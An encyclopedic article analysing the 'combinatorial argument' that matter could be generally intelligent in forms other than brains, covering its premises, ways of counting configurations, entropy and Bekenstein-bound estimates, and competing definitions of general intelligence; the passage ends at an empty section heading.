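# The combinatorial argument that matter can be generally intelligent in forms other than brains

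## The argument and where it comes from

The combinatorial argument is an argument that objects other than brains could be generally intelligent. A kilogram and a half of matter could be arranged as a rock, a puddle, a radio or a human brain, and the number of possible arrangements has more digits than anyone could write down. Almost none of these arrangements can think. But a tiny share of an enormous number can still be enormous, so there may be a great many that can, and it would be odd if all of them were brains. People who believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe use this kind of reasoning early in their case, to show that a thinking machine is possible.

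In numbered form, with "configuration" for one way of arranging the matter in a given region, the argument runs:

1. Brains show that some configurations of matter are generally intelligent.
2. The number N of possible configurations is enormous.
3. The fraction f of configurations that are generally intelligent is tiny, but not so tiny that N × f is small.
4. Brains are only a small part of what f covers.
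5. So many generally intelligent configurations are not brains.

Popular versions of the argument usually state premises 1 and 2 (brains are generally intelligent, and atoms can form countless other things) but omit premises 3 and 4, which the conclusion also needs.

In a toy space with N = 10^100 configurations, the number of thinking objects, N × f, is 10^40 if f is 10^−60 but only ten if f is 10^−99. Both fractions are nearly zero, and premises 1 and 2 are equally consistent with either. The existence of brains shows only that the count is at least one.

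Premise 4 matters even more. If the count really is 10^40, but every one of those configurations is a brain with a molecule or two in a different place, then premises 1 to 3 are true and the conclusion is false. If b is the fraction of the space that brains take up, the conclusion concerns N × (f − b). A large N × f is evidence about that quantity only if b is much smaller than f, which is premise 4. So anyone who grants premises 3 and 4 has already granted the conclusion. The size of N can help only by making those two premises more believable, and it isn't obvious that it does. The support may have to come from facts about brains and computers instead.

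### Definitions

Several of the terms in this debate have looser everyday senses, so it helps to fix them.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Configuration | One way of arranging the matter in a given region, at a stated level of detail |
| Configuration space | The set of all configurations under consideration; N is its size |
| Microstate | A configuration in full detail, down to the state of every particle |
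| Design | A class of microstates that work in the same way and so count as one kind of machine or organism |
| Measure | The rule that assigns sizes to parts of a space |
| Fraction (f) | The share of the configuration space that has a given property, relative to a measure |
| Count (N × f) | The number of configurations with the property |
| General intelligence | The ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of tasks, including new ones |
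| Existence proof | A demonstration that at least one thing of a kind exists or can exist |
| Multiple realizability | The claim that physically different systems can produce the same mental capacity |
| Reachability | Whether a feasible process, such as evolution or engineering, can arrive at a configuration |
| Counting argument | An argument that draws a conclusion about what exists or is likely from how many possibilities have a property |

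Someone who claims that there are many intelligent configurations could be counting microstates or designs, and a large number of microstates is less impressive. A brain that warms by a hundredth of a degree enters a new microstate but keeps the same design. One person eating breakfast therefore passes through an enormous number of intelligent microstates without adding a new kind of intelligent thing.

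In a finite space where every configuration has equal weight, the measure is a count of configurations. In an infinite space, counting is not enough, and "fraction" has no meaning until someone picks a rule for it. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if you list them in the usual order, but you can make the even numbers any share you like by reordering the list.

General intelligence has no agreed definition. The definition in the table does not involve consciousness and is close to one given by the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), he described general intelligence as the ability "to learn new concepts and employ them in unfamiliar contexts".

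An existence proof shows that something can be done, but very little about how else it might be done. Anders Sandberg makes this point about energy in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). He argues that the brain's power consumption is a "proof of existence" that a system can think using that much power, and that other systems could do the same mental tasks using far less or far more. The brain also serves as an existence proof in premise 1.

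### Where the pieces come from

The argument combines statements that different people made for different purposes, mostly while writing about AI risk. No single paper is the canonical source for it.

The best-known related claim comes from physics. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek urged readers to take AI more seriously in an article for *The Independent*, "Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence". They wrote that no physical law precludes particles from "being organised in ways that perform even more advanced computations" than the particles in human brains do. This goes further than the conclusion of the combinatorial argument because it concerns systems better than brains. It is also weaker, because they claimed only that physics does not forbid such systems and did not estimate their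 number or fraction. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) used the same vocabulary when he took up the physicist's view that everything is "simply an arrangement of elementary particles", but he was concerned there with how hard it would be to define a good goal for an AI.

The counting comes from a separate tradition, which treats minds as points in a space. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman on the structure of the space of possible minds. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, who describes a map of this space. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest of the huge map is minds in general.

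*Mind design space is wide*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, supposes that the designer of a mind faces at least a billion choices with two options each. There would then be at least 2^1,000,000,000 distinct mind designs, a number about 301 million digits long. Any claim that every possible mind has some property P has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one mind has P has that many chances to be true. An older version of the argument covers every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits, which raises the number of chances to two to the trillionth power.

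This is a good warning against generalising about all minds from the human case. As a defence of premise 3 it is weaker, because the space in question contains minds and nothing else. Every one of the 2^1,000,000,000 combinations already counts as a working mind, so the question of what fraction of configurations work at all has dropped out. The word "chances" also needs care. The claim that some mind can name the largest prime number has just as many chances to be true, and it fails at every one of them, because there is no largest prime. (Whether a large number of candidates makes even one success likely is a question for later.)

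Yampolskiy's paper gives a proof that the number of possible minds is infinite, which shows how easily an argument can produce a large count. He treats minds as programs. Each program is a string of binary digits, so each mind corresponds to a whole number, though not every whole number encodes a mind. A mind whose favourite number is 7 can be copied with the favourite number changed to 8, then 9, and so on without end. If a single different fact makes a different mind, there are infinitely many minds. A second version of the proof adds a delay of one nanosecond after each step of the computation, then two nanoseconds, and so on. Both versions are valid if such small differences count, but both produce endless near-copies of one mind. In the table's terms, they multiply microstates and leave the number of designs roughly unchanged.

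*Artificial Fun* (2016), which builds on Yampolskiy's paper, makes the much bolder claim that the majority of possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, because human minds can run only a limited number of the possible cognitive algorithms. This doesn't follow, since the algorithms that humans cannot run might mostly be worse than the ones they can. "Majority" also has no clear meaning in an infinite set without a measure.

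The closest thing to the whole argument is a 2015 exchange about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk. In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek*, the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt asks readers to picture a library that holds every possible computer program. He took the idea from Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every book of 1,312,000 characters in a 25-letter alphabet. That makes 25^1,312,000 books, or roughly 10^1,834,097, nearly all of them gibberish. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in a blog post, *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, using two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A set is Vast if it has far more members than the observable universe has elementary particles, and Vanishing if only one in a Vast number of the library's items belongs to it. The readable books in the Library of Babel are both Vast and Vanishing, and Häggström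 took the superhumanly intelligent programs in Husfeldt's library to be both as well.

The phrase "Vast but Vanishing" summarizes premise 3, but Häggström did not try to prove the premise for intelligent programs, and says only that their number is "presumably" Vast. The exchange also gives some support to premise 4. Husfeldt points out that if no program in the library were far better than a human brain, Einstein's brain would be about the smartest thing that the laws of logic allow. He finds it unlikely, and a little smug, to suppose that evolution on one planet hit on the ultimate problem-solver within a few million generations. Häggström sums up their agreement in nearly the same terms as the combinatorial argument, writing that the brain is probably far from "an optimal arrangement of matter to produce intelligence".

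However, the two of them were counting programs, not arrangements of matter. To apply their counts to matter, they rely on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on the processes a system carries out and not on what the system is made of. On that view, a computer running the right program is one of the intelligent configurations of matter. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept every number in the exchange and still deny that any of them bears on minds.

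Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without using the library. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he describes the human brain as an "extremely specific and limited organ", subject to constraints on cell count, energy, communication speed, signalling frequency, memory and much else. Some possible cognitive systems are free of some or all of these constraints. He cites variation in ability among humans and across species, and machines that already match or beat people at particular tasks. This evidence supports premise 4 directly, and would even if N were small.

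### Possible, buildable, built

People who use the argument often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that intelligent things other than brains are possible, that someone can build one, and that someone will. An atom-for-atom copy of the *Mona Lisa* is possible, since the original exists, yet no one knows how to make one. Many things that engineers could make will never exist because nobody wants them enough.

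In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris goes straight from the observation that matter can give rise to general intelligence, as it has in brains, to a prediction about machines. He says that if people keep building "systems of atoms" with more and more intelligent behaviour, they will eventually build general intelligence into machines, unless something interrupts them. He states one of the premises he needs, that people will keep improving their machines. But he also holds that any rate of progress is enough. This assumes that progress won't level off below general intelligence, which could happen even if machines improved every year.

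Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more explicit about the gap. In *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the human brain is intelligent, so intelligence is physically possible, so engineers can "probably" build a machine that has it. They support the last step with past scientific successes. Nineteenth-century scientists as eminent as Lord Kelvin thought that living things lay beyond the reach of ordinary physics, but chemists and biologists went on to explain and reproduce one piece of life after another. This history is evidence that someone can build an intelligent machine, but it doesn't depend on the size of a configuration space. The examples are also all successes, and how often such guesses prove right depends on how many others failed or are still unresolved.

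Husfeldt accepts that a program far superior to every human brain exists somewhere in his library, but argues that we may never find it because the library is too big to search. Häggström disagrees, since evolution found its way to the human brain without searching everything. The philosophers Shulman and Bostrom complicate this appeal to evolution. Any observers will find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however unlikely that was, so the fact that it arose here is weaker evidence that it evolves easily than it seems. These arguments are about how hard intelligence is to reach. They don't affect premise 1, because brains exist even if evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce them.

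The case for AI risk assumes that things other than brains can be generally intelligent. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a standard formulation of the case whose first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. If only brains could be generally intelligent, that premise would be false, and the rest of the case depends on it.

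A single intelligent system other than a brain would be enough to show that intelligence doesn't require a brain, so the argument doesn't need to conclude that there are many. The number matters when people ask how hard such systems are to find or what they would want. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps the reasoning of people who argue about AI risk, one speaker argues that the space of artificial minds is much larger than the part evolution produced, so an instinct for self-preservation is not inevitable in them. This counting argument is about goals and needs its own premises.

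## What a configuration of matter is and how many there are

The number N of possible configurations is enormous on any reasonable way of counting, so premise 2 holds. But N has no single value, because it depends on how finely one describes the matter. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein (2001), in *Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics*, gives the example of a piece of iron. A chemist working out the iron's entropy counts the states of its atoms. An engineer who wants to store data on magnetic tape counts only the states of its magnetic domains, small regions that each have one direction of magnetisation. Both counts are correct, but the engineer's is much smaller because a great many atomic states correspond to each domain state.

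Physics determines which microstates are distinct, but what counts as a separate design is partly a matter of choice. Two radios of the same model with different scratches are one design. It is less clear whether a radio with valves and a radio with transistors are one design or two. Minds are even harder to count. Yampolskiy suggests that one person may in effect be several minds, depending on whether they are drunk, exhausted or starving.

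Classical physics gives no finite count of microstates, because a particle can sit at any of infinitely many points in a box. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) notes that, gravity aside, classical physics puts no limit on how much information fits in a given region. Quantum mechanics allows a finite count because it treats two states as fully separate only if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Bekenstein gives the example of a particle whose spin can point up, down, left or right. The spin stores only one bit, rather than the two bits that four separate states could store, because left and right are each combinations of up and down, and no measurement can reliably tell all four apart.

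### A brain's weight of water

Entropy lets us count microstates without listing them. The formula is S = k ln W, where S is an object's entropy, W is the number of microstates it could be in given its large-scale properties (such as temperature and pressure), and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. The formula is on Ludwig Boltzmann's tomb, but Max Planck came up with it, as Seth Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

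Water is a convenient test case because chemists have measured its entropy very precisely, and because a brain is mostly water. CODATA, an international committee that publishes agreed values for physical quantities, gives the entropy of liquid water at 25 °C as 69.95 joules per kelvin for each mole. A mole of water weighs 18.015 grams, according to Water Structure and Science's *Water Properties (including isotopologues)*. For 1.4 kilograms, roughly the mass of a human brain, the calculation goes as follows:

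- 1,400 g ÷ 18.015 g/mol ≈ 77.7 mol
- S ≈ 77.7 mol × 69.95 J/(K mol) ≈ 5,440 J/K
- ln W = S/k ≈ 3.94 × 10^26
- W ≈ 10^(1.71 × 10^26)

Printing all the digits of W at a billion per second would take more than five billion years. The water contains about 4.7 × 10^25 molecules, and W is as large as it would be if each could independently be in any of about 4,500 states. That is about 12 bits per molecule, or 5.7 × 10^26 bits in total.

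W is a low estimate of N because it covers only liquid water at one temperature and pressure, and none of those microstates is a brain. A space that also included carbon, silicon and copper would be larger. *Computational capacity of the universe* defines the number of bits a system can hold as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct quantum states open to it, given its energy, volume, electric charge and so on. Anyone who quotes a value of N therefore needs to state what they are holding fixed. The number rises steeply if the matter doesn't have to remain matter. In his talk *The Computational Universe*, Lloyd (2002) estimated that a kilogram could hold about 10^30 bits if it turned entirely into radiation, which he compared to a nuclear fireball.

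### The Bekenstein bound

There is also a ceiling that applies whatever the object is made of. The Bekenstein bound limits the entropy of anything with a given energy and size, and therefore the number of microstates it can have. In bits, the formula is

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where E is the object's total energy (including the energy equivalent of its mass), R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light.

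Bekenstein offers a simple argument for a rougher version of the bound. Suppose an object falls into a black hole somewhat larger than itself. Black holes slowly radiate energy, and we can choose the starting distance so that the hole radiates exactly the object's energy, E, during the fall. The hole then ends with its original mass, and therefore its original entropy, while the object has been replaced by radiation. Total entropy cannot decrease, so the radiation must have at least as much entropy as the object had. The radiation's entropy is roughly proportional to E times the size of the hole, and the hole only has to be a few times larger than the object, so the object's entropy can't have exceeded a modest multiple of E × R.

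With mass M in kilograms and R in metres, the limit is about 2.58 × 10^43 × M × R bits. Frank Tipler gives this conversion in *Genesis*, an otherwise speculative paper on cosmology. A brain of 1.4 kilograms in a sphere of radius 7 centimetres could hold at most 2.5 × 10^42 bits, or about 10^(7.6 × 10^41) microstates.

| What the count covers | Bits | Microstates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 kg of liquid water at 25 °C | 5.7 × 10^26 | 10^(1.71 × 10^26) |
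| 1 kg of matter turned into radiation (Lloyd) | about 10^30 | about 10^(3 × 10^29) |
| Bekenstein bound for 1.4 kg within 7 cm | 2.5 × 10^42 | 10^(7.6 × 10^41) |

Ordinary objects hold far less information than the bound allows. Tipler calculates that a hydrogen atom could hold about four million bits under the bound, whereas it typically holds less than one bit.

Physicists also disagree about what the bound limits. Horacio Casini proved a precise version of it in 2008. But in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) describe the popular reading, that it limits all the information matter can carry, as "folklore rather than established fact". They studied a channel in which the sender has access to all of space and an accelerating receiver can reach only part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound, but zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource, obeyed it only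 when Hayden and Wang restricted the sender as well as the receiver. This doesn't threaten premise 2, because the figure for water is already enormous and doesn't depend on the bound.

### Why a large count of microstates is cheap

A brain at one moment of one thought could be in any of a vast number of microstates, because moving one water molecule leaves the person's mind as it was. Lloyd estimates that a full description of how every atom in an inchworm's body is jiggling would take about Avogadro's number of bits, or 6 × 10^23. An inchworm could therefore be in any of about 10^(1.8 × 10^23) microstates, which is far more than the number of kinds of inchworm.

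This makes premise 3 very easy to satisfy if N counts microstates. Take the figure for water as a stand-in for N, and suppose purely for illustration that the fraction f of intelligent microstates is 10^(−10^24), which is a decimal point followed by about a trillion trillion zeros and then a one. The count is

N × f = 10^(1.71 × 10^26 − 10^24) ≈ 10^(1.70 × 10^26)

Multiplying by this absurdly small fraction removed less than one percent of N's digits.

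Work in cosmology on *Boltzmann brains*, which are brains that might form by chance out of random fluctuations, helps to explain why. To estimate how often this would happen, *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) defines an object's information content as the difference between its maximum possible entropy and its actual entropy. If all microstates have equal weight, each bit of that difference halves the fraction f of microstates that qualify, so an object with an information content of I bits has f = 2^(−I). The assumed fraction of 10^(−10^24) corresponds to about 3.3 × 10^24 bits. That would be a very demanding specification, but the water has 5.7 × 10^26 bits, so it would fix only one bit in every 170 and leave the others free.

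For only one microstate to have a property, that property would have to fix the state of practically every molecule. No property that an object keeps while its molecules move around can do that. So if 1.4 kilograms of matter can form a working toaster, it can do so in a vast number of microstates. The number of intelligent configurations is large for the same reason, and it would still be large if every one of them were a human brain.

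### Counting designs by their descriptions

A count of designs would be more informative, but it requires a way to list them. One method is to write a description of each design in binary digits and count the descriptions. There is one string with no digits, two with one digit, four with two digits, and so on, so the number of strings with n digits or fewer is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1

If each string describes at most one design, no more than 2^(n+1) − 1 designs have descriptions of n bits or fewer. The actual number is lower because many strings will describe no design, and several may describe the same one.

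For descriptions of up to a billion bits, the limit is about 10^(3 × 10^8). That is far more than the number of particles in the observable universe, but a tiny fraction of the number of microstates of a brain's weight of water. If only 10^(−10^24) of these descriptions specified something intelligent, as in the example above, the expected count would be effectively zero. So a fraction estimated for microstates can't be applied to designs. For there to be as many descriptions as microstates of the water, n would have to be about 5.7 × 10^26, and a description that long could specify the water molecule by molecule.

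Most long strings can't be shortened by much. There are 2^n strings of exactly n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−9) strings that are at least ten bits shorter. Since each short string can stand for only one long one, fewer than one in 500 of the long strings can be shortened by ten bits or more. The rest contain almost no pattern that could be used to shorten them. The length of the shortest program that produces a string is its Kolmogorov complexity. Yampolskiy proposes using it to measure how complex a mind's design is, and adds that there is no general way to compute it.

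Long descriptions can also inflate the count, as the favourite numbers in Yampolskiy's proof do. Suppose a program of a billion bits produces a mind, and someone gives this mind another billion random bits to memorise. There are 2^1,000,000,000 ways to choose those bits, so there are that many two-billion-bit descriptions. Most of them are incompressible, but the minds they describe all work in exactly the same way, so there is only one design.

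### Minds as software

Yampolskiy's claim that every mind corresponds to a whole number depends on several assumptions. He starts from materialism, the view that minds are entirely physical, and infers that an accurate software simulation of a human or animal mind is possible and would itself be a mind. Since such a simulation is a program, he equates the space of minds with the space of programs that behave intelligently when run.

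Yampolskiy acknowledges that a string on its own isn't a mind, so he assumes that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory, is available to run each one. This is a large assumption in a debate about matter, because a program that needs more memory than the Bekenstein bound allows could run on the idealised machine but not on any 1.4-kilogram object. A program that takes a trillion years to answer a question would also be a poor problem-solver. Yampolskiy accepts part of this point. He argues that there is no largest mind among programs, but that if a mind must have a body, the physical limits of computation may determine how large it can be.

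Treating minds as programs also doesn't let us count them. Yampolskiy describes a procedure that would list every mind by going through the whole numbers in order, checking whether each one encodes a mind, and keeping those that do. The checking is difficult because Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Yampolskiy suggests an arbitrary time limit on each check, which makes the procedure workable but would miss any mind that takes longer to show its intelligence.

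### How the fraction depends on the way of counting

The fraction of configurations that have a property can vary a great deal with how we count them, even when every case is easy to check. For example, a box might have two switches and a lamp, and the property of interest might be that the lamp lights when, and only when, both switches are on.

One way to build the box is to give it a small program that lists whether the lamp is on or off for each of the four settings of the switches. There are 2^4 = 16 such programs, and exactly one has the property, so the fraction is 1/16.

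Another way is to use a circuit with a single gate. The gate can be an AND gate, which turns on when both of its inputs are on, or an OR gate, which turns on when at least one is. Each of the gate's two inputs can be connected to either switch, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 circuits. The two circuits that have an AND gate with one input connected to each switch have the property, so the fraction is now 1/4.

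If we count microstates, and all eight circuits have the same number of them, the fraction is still 1/4. But if the manufacturer seals a quarter of a gram of water inside the casing of every AND gate, the number of microstates of those circuits is multiplied by about 10^(3 × 10^22), though the water has no effect on the lamp. Almost all the microstates then belong to the four circuits with AND gates, two of which have the property, so the fraction rises to almost exactly 1/2. If the water is in the OR gates instead, the fraction falls to about 10^(−3 × 10^22).

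| Way of counting | Fraction of boxes with the property |
|---|---|
| Programs | 1/16 |
| Circuits | 1/4 |
| Microstates, with water in the AND gates | almost exactly 1/2 |
| Microstates, with water in the OR gates | about 10^(−3 × 10^22) |

A critic of the combinatorial argument can object that "the fraction of matter that is intelligent" means nothing until someone chooses a measure. The principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal weight, doesn't settle the choice, because it doesn't specify whether the possibilities are programs, circuits or microstates. Every fraction that researchers have measured is relative to a particular space of possibilities and way of counting them.

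Physics doesn't settle which measure to use. Lloyd explains that a standard method in thermodynamics gives equal probability to every state within a narrow range of energies. This is sensible for matter that is rearranged at random, and so for asking how often a brain would form by accident. But evolution and engineers don't pick microstates at random, so it's unclear why the measure should be relevant to what they produce. It also gives the most weight to whichever objects have the most entropy, as the drop of water shows.

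The best reply to the critic is that a claim of mere existence doesn't depend on the measure. In a finite space where every configuration has some weight above zero, the fraction with a property is above zero if and only if at least one configuration has it. All four rows of the table agree that a box with the right behaviour exists. Likewise, if even one generally intelligent configuration is not a brain, no choice of weights can make it disappear. (In an infinite space this can fail. The even prime numbers are a vanishing share of all whole numbers, but there is still one of them.)

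This reply supports only the weaker conclusion that something other than a brain could be generally intelligent. Whether there are many such things still depends on what one counts. Neither the reply nor a larger N provides an example of one.

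## What makes a configuration generally intelligent

Counting the generally intelligent configurations requires a definition of general intelligence. The definition "the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of tasks" doesn't specify which tasks matter, how well a system has to do them, or how much practice it may have first. Researchers have proposed more exact definitions, but a configuration can meet one and fail to meet another.

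### Performance across all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys how psychologists and AI researchers use the word "intelligence", then defines it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning the coins if it is right. One head is always the best guess if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

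The agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where:

- π is the agent.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity (the length in bits of its shortest program).
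- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The weights favour agents that look for simple explanations first. They also give complicated environments very little influence on an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

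Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and the machine can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have earned a reward after each observation scores higher. A program that also stores its own previous action scores higher still, because it can master a game that gives a reward only when the player alternates between two buttons. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, gets the top score.

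Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would fall on this scale. Much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory information, and they suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might not be far behind people, or might even beat them. Nobody can check, because Υ cannot be computed exactly. This affects premise 1, since whether brains count as generally intelligent depends on the cutoff.

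The cutoff can't be zero. One of the environments in E gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every agent scores above zero. If any positive score were enough, every agent would count as generally intelligent, including one that never does anything, such as a rock.

The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter take to be small for reasonable languages. But a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a language that gives enormous weight to an environment that permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from a particular policy. If the policy is to do nothing, then an agent that does nothing gets very nearly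 the top score. They regard such languages as unnatural, but report that attempts to define a natural one have failed.

### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone. When a programmer writes a chatbot's answer to every question by hand, the intelligence is the programmer's. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

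Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty measures, from 0 to 1, how much the solution must differ from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. Chollet multiplies each task's score by the value he places on the task, then averages over the tasks in a chosen range.

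Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Both had priors of 0.1, but the first needed experience of 0.1 and the second needed 0.9. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5, and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. By this measure the first is five times as intelligent, although they are equally good at the task.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He argues that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one researchers can currently measure. Human minds are quite specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

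### Competence at human tasks

A third approach is to check whether a system meets a standard of human performance. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead proposed several levels, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises. A "competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at the 90th, and an "exceptional" one at the 99th.

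These standards are easier to apply than Legg and Hutter's formula, but they can exclude a lot of brains. A newborn baby fails all of them. If the standard is the 50th percentile of skilled adults, about half of skilled adults fail it on any one task. If abilities at different tasks were independent, only one skilled adult in 1,024 would reach the 50th percentile on all ten of ten tasks. More would actually do so, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but a strict version of the standard would still exclude most brains.

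A standard based on tests can also admit machines with little general ability. Legg and Hutter describe a computer with a separate hand-made method for each common kind of IQ question. It might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless for anything else. More varied tests would help, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticises existing tests for not covering the full breadth of human cognition.

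*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance-based definitions risk being so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. It criticizes Chollet's approach as too narrow, because in practice the approach relies on a particular kind of abstract puzzle and may measure skill at those puzzles instead.

The following table shows how some objects would probably fare if each definition had a cutoff near the level of a typical adult.

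| Object | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | No | No |
| Newborn baby | Unknown | Yes, given time to learn | No |
| Fast learner in seven-dimensional worlds that can't do human tasks | Possibly | No | No |
| Computer with a hand-made method for every test question | No | No | Yes |
| Impossibly large table of ideal responses | Yes | No | Yes |

Changing the definition of general intelligence can add some objects to the set that qualify and remove others, so the combinatorial argument must use the same definition and cutoff in its premises and conclusion. Someone who calls brains intelligent because they learn efficiently can't then count machines that pass tests but don't learn efficiently.

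### Brains that last an instant

A Boltzmann brain, assembled by chance, could match a living person's brain particle for particle. In empty space it would have no blood supply or senses and would fall apart before it could finish a thought. If general intelligence depended only on how particles are arranged at a single instant, this brain would be generally intelligent, because the living person's brain has the same arrangement and is generally intelligent.

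The definitions all concern what a system does over time. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up rewards over a series of steps, and Chollet's includes a period of training. An object that disappears before its first action can't do well on either. So whether a configuration is generally intelligent depends on how it would behave after it forms, which depends partly on its surroundings.

A microstate includes the particles' motion as well as their positions. Positions alone don't determine what happens even in the next moment. If every atom in a brain were in its normal place but moving as fast as the atoms of a gas at 10,000 °C, the brain would explode. But a microstate of 1.4 kilograms of matter doesn't include the oxygen, food and conversation that a brain needs from outside.

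One way to deal with this is to count configurations of a larger region, such as a room with a person in it. N is then the number of ways to arrange everything in the room. Another is to keep the region small and specify standard surroundings. A brain-sized object then qualifies if it would learn and solve problems when supplied with power, materials and a way to communicate. An unplugged computer could pass this test, and so could a Boltzmann brain if someone could get it into a body quickly enough.

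A configuration counts as generally intelligent only if its surroundings don't provide too much help. Otherwise, a heap of sand would count if its surroundings included a factory that turned sand into intelligent computers, and so would almost any heap of the right material.

Michael Timothy Bennett makes a related criticism of Legg and Hutter's definition and of Chollet's. In *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that both wrongly treat intelligence as a property of software. The same software can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the environment in which someone judges the result. This is less of a problem for a count of physical configurations, since a configuration includes the hardware, but the description must also include the environment.

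### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. Someone has already worked out a sensible reply to everything a person might type, so the machine can hold a normal conversation. Block used this example to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, because the machine does no thinking of its own.

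Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could get a high score on their measure. They don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. But the machine scores close to zero on Chollet's measure, because its table contains every solution from the start and leaves nothing to generalise.

For a count of physical configurations, though, the more important question is whether the table would fit anywhere. Suppose that it has to cover everything a person could type in 1,000 characters, using the 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks. The number of entries is

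30^1,000 ≈ 10^1,477

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store an entire reply, there would be too few atoms by a factor of about 10^1,397. They would run out once the input was longer than 54 characters, about the length of a short sentence.

Most of the 10^1,477 strings are gibberish, so a smaller table could leave those out. Legg and Hutter cite a figure of about one bit of information per character for English, which is low because English is so predictable. This suggests that there are around 2^1,000, or 10^301, plausible strings of 1,000 characters, which is still far too many for anyone to build the table.

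Leike and Hutter prove more generally that a finite table can come as close as you like to AIXI's score. The table stores what AIXI would do for the first k steps, and after that it can do anything. This works because their version of the measure gives less weight to later rewards. If each step counts for 5% less than the one before, the first 90 steps carry 99% of the weight. With two possible signals from the environment at each step, a table for 90 steps would need about 2^90 entries, or 10^27. With 256 possible signals, it would need about 10^217.

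A configuration can be logically possible but physically impossible. Block's table is a valid program and would appear in Husfeldt's library or on Yampolskiy's list of minds, but it needs far more memory than the Bekenstein bound allows a brain-sized object. Any object of that size that can converse about everything must produce most of its replies by a method more compact than a table, which requires exploiting patterns in language and in the world. People who disagree about whether Block's machine is intelligent can therefore agree on how many configurations of an ordinary-sized region are generally intelligent.

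### Whether a rock computes everything

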